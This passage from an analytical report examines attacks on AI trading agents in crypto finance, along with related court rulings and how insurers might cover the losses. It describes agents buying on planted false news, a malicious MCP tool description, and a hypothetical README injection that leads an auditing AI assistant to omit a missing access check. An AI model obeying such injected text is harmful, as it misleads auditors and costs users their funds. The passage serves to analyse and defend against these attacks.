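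When an agent buys on false news, the pool fills the order correctly, so this too is an attack on an agent. Mao and colleagues point out that limits on each agent can't prevent the combined effect of many agents reacting to the same signal, since every trade may follow the rules set by the agent's owner. They suggest market-wide trading halts and a greater variety of models.

The attack also becomes a contract exploit if a lender relies on the pool's price. In the earlier example, the attacker and the misled agents bought until the pool held 150 ETH and 666,667 tokens, which raised the price from 0.0001 to 0.000225 ETH. Suppose the token's creator holds another 500,000 tokens, and a contract lends 75% of their value at the pool's price. The creator could borrow 37.5 ETH before the false news and 84.4 ETH after it. Selling the tokens into the pool then would bring in only 64.3 ETH. If the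 price fell back, the lender would hold tokens worth at most 50 ETH against a loan of 84.4 ETH. A price averaged over a longer period could have protected the lender, but the agents would still have lost money.

*An agent that approves a malicious contract.* The answer depends on the contract's history:

- If the contract was malicious from the start, its code does what its author intended and the token contract correctly honours the allowance. No flaw needs repair, so this is an attack on the agent.
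- If an honest contract had a flaw that let a thief spend other people's allowances, this is a contract exploit. A careful human could have signed the same approval.
- If the administrator replaced honest code after the approval, neither label fits well. The agent read the contract correctly on the day. It could still have noticed that the code was replaceable and granted a smaller allowance.

An operator can also win approval for a harmless MCP tool that agents use and later add malicious instructions to its description. Zealynx calls this a rug pull.

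Zealynx also describes a predicted attack that combines both kinds, though no one has observed it. A client hides an instruction in its README telling an auditor's AI assistant that access checks on the withdrawal function are outside the scope of the audit. The assistant reports no problem, the human auditor signs the report, and a thief later exploits the missing check. Either a correct contract or an assistant that ignored the instruction would have prevented the theft. Zealynx advises removing invisible characters from client files and repeating the review without the README.

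### What courts have decided

The nearest legal precedents involve traders who misled conventional software rather than language models. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a DeFi trading and lending service. He traded with himself to raise the price of Mango's token, then borrowed against his inflated position. He returned about $67 million that month, after a vote by Mango's token holders, and kept the rest. In 2024, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud committed through electronic communications).

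In 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Avraham Eisenberg's convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because they had not proved he made a false statement. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge reasoned that the platform measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misstated it. Mango had no terms of service, and there was no evidence that pressing "borrow" meant promising to repay.

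The law firm WeirFoulds notes that the ruling did not hold that people may do anything the code permits, as the slogan "code is law" implies. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) adds that the court judged the alleged manipulation on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market, not by what Mango's software allowed.

Prosecutors have appealed, arguing that Mango's user guide did require borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral, and that Mango's algorithm was "just computer code", no different from the software banks use to approve loans. If the appeal court accepted that comparison, it would be easier to argue that lying to an AI agent defrauds the people whose money the agent controls.

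A later case involved deceiving trading bots. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023 at the expense of bots that front-run large orders. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*, relaying a CoinDesk report, describes how:

1. The brothers placed eight bait orders in Ethereum's public queue. The bots planned to buy ahead of them and sell once the price rose.
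2. Ethereum's validators, the computers that add new blocks of transactions, take turns. When the brothers' validator had its turn, an intermediary called a relay offered it a block containing the bots' trades.
3. The validator signed a header that could not belong to a valid block. The relay did not check the faulty fields and revealed the block's contents.
4. The brothers built their own block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

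After a jury could not agree in 2025, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of wire fraud on 16 November 2026, relying partly on the Eisenberg ruling. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that the bait orders contained no promise about which block they would appear in, and that prosecutors had not shown that signing a header promises a valid block. Clarke distinguished this from spoofing, where traders break a regulated market's rules by placing orders they intend to cancel. Ethereum had no comparable terms binding the brothers. Steptoe suggests that clearer rules might have brought the case closer to spoofing.

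Neither ruling covers AI agents, but their reasoning suggests that the wording of an attack could matter. A post falsely claiming that thieves have emptied a treasury is a false statement of fact, the element missing in both cases. "Send 0.001 ETH to this address" states nothing false, although calling the address "my other account" might. Information injection could therefore be easier to prosecute as wire fraud than a bare prompt injection, even though an agent misled by false information makes the trade willingly. Other offences, such as unauthorised access to a computer, may fit prompt injection better. An agent's operator could also write terms that forbid injections, but a stranger replying on X may never have accepted them.

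Contract exploits can still lead to criminal trials. In late September 2026, a prosecutor told a Manhattan jury that a cybersecurity consultant had stolen about $53 million by exploiting software bugs at Uranium Finance, the exchange whose 2021 theft appeared in A1's tests. According to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*, the defence argued that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard". If a thief has an AI agent write the exploit, prosecutors would also have to link the agent to its user.

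### Who bears the loss

Courts have mostly dealt with attackers, who may be impossible to find or unable to repay. A victim might instead blame the model's provider, the developer of the agent framework, the maker of a tool or the company that deployed the agent. Mao and colleagues warn that when responsibility is spread this widely, none of them has enough reason to pay for thorough security.

One proposal for anti-money-laundering rules is that the company running the wallet infrastructure should monitor transactions, while whoever deploys an agent should prove their identity. This doesn't cover Grok's wallet, which had no deployer to identify. The proposal also doesn't settle who repays stolen money. Bankr's responsibility for the theft depends partly on why its old block on Grok's replies was missing. Zealynx says Bankr removed the block deliberately, while Bankr's founder said it was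 left out during a rewrite.

In the Grok theft, all the money recovered came from the attacker, and Bankr promised to reimburse the 14 later victims itself. An insurer would need a rule for which losses to cover. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes payment mandates, which would let an insurer apply such a rule without establishing the model's reasoning. The transfer from Grok's wallet would have broken any sensible mandate, but a purchase prompted by false news would probably comply, and the owner would bear the loss.

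An insurer would also have to allow for many agents failing together. Suppose it covers 10,000 agents, each with an enforced cap of $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing that amount in a year. The expected loss is $100,000. If the thefts are independent, the total will usually be within about $20,000 of that. If the same malicious text works on either all the agents or none, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 million. Insurers of smart contracts have a similar problem, because one exploit can hit every depositor, but the ledger shows them which customers used the contract. Agents that share a model are harder to identify, especially when a router chooses the model for each request.
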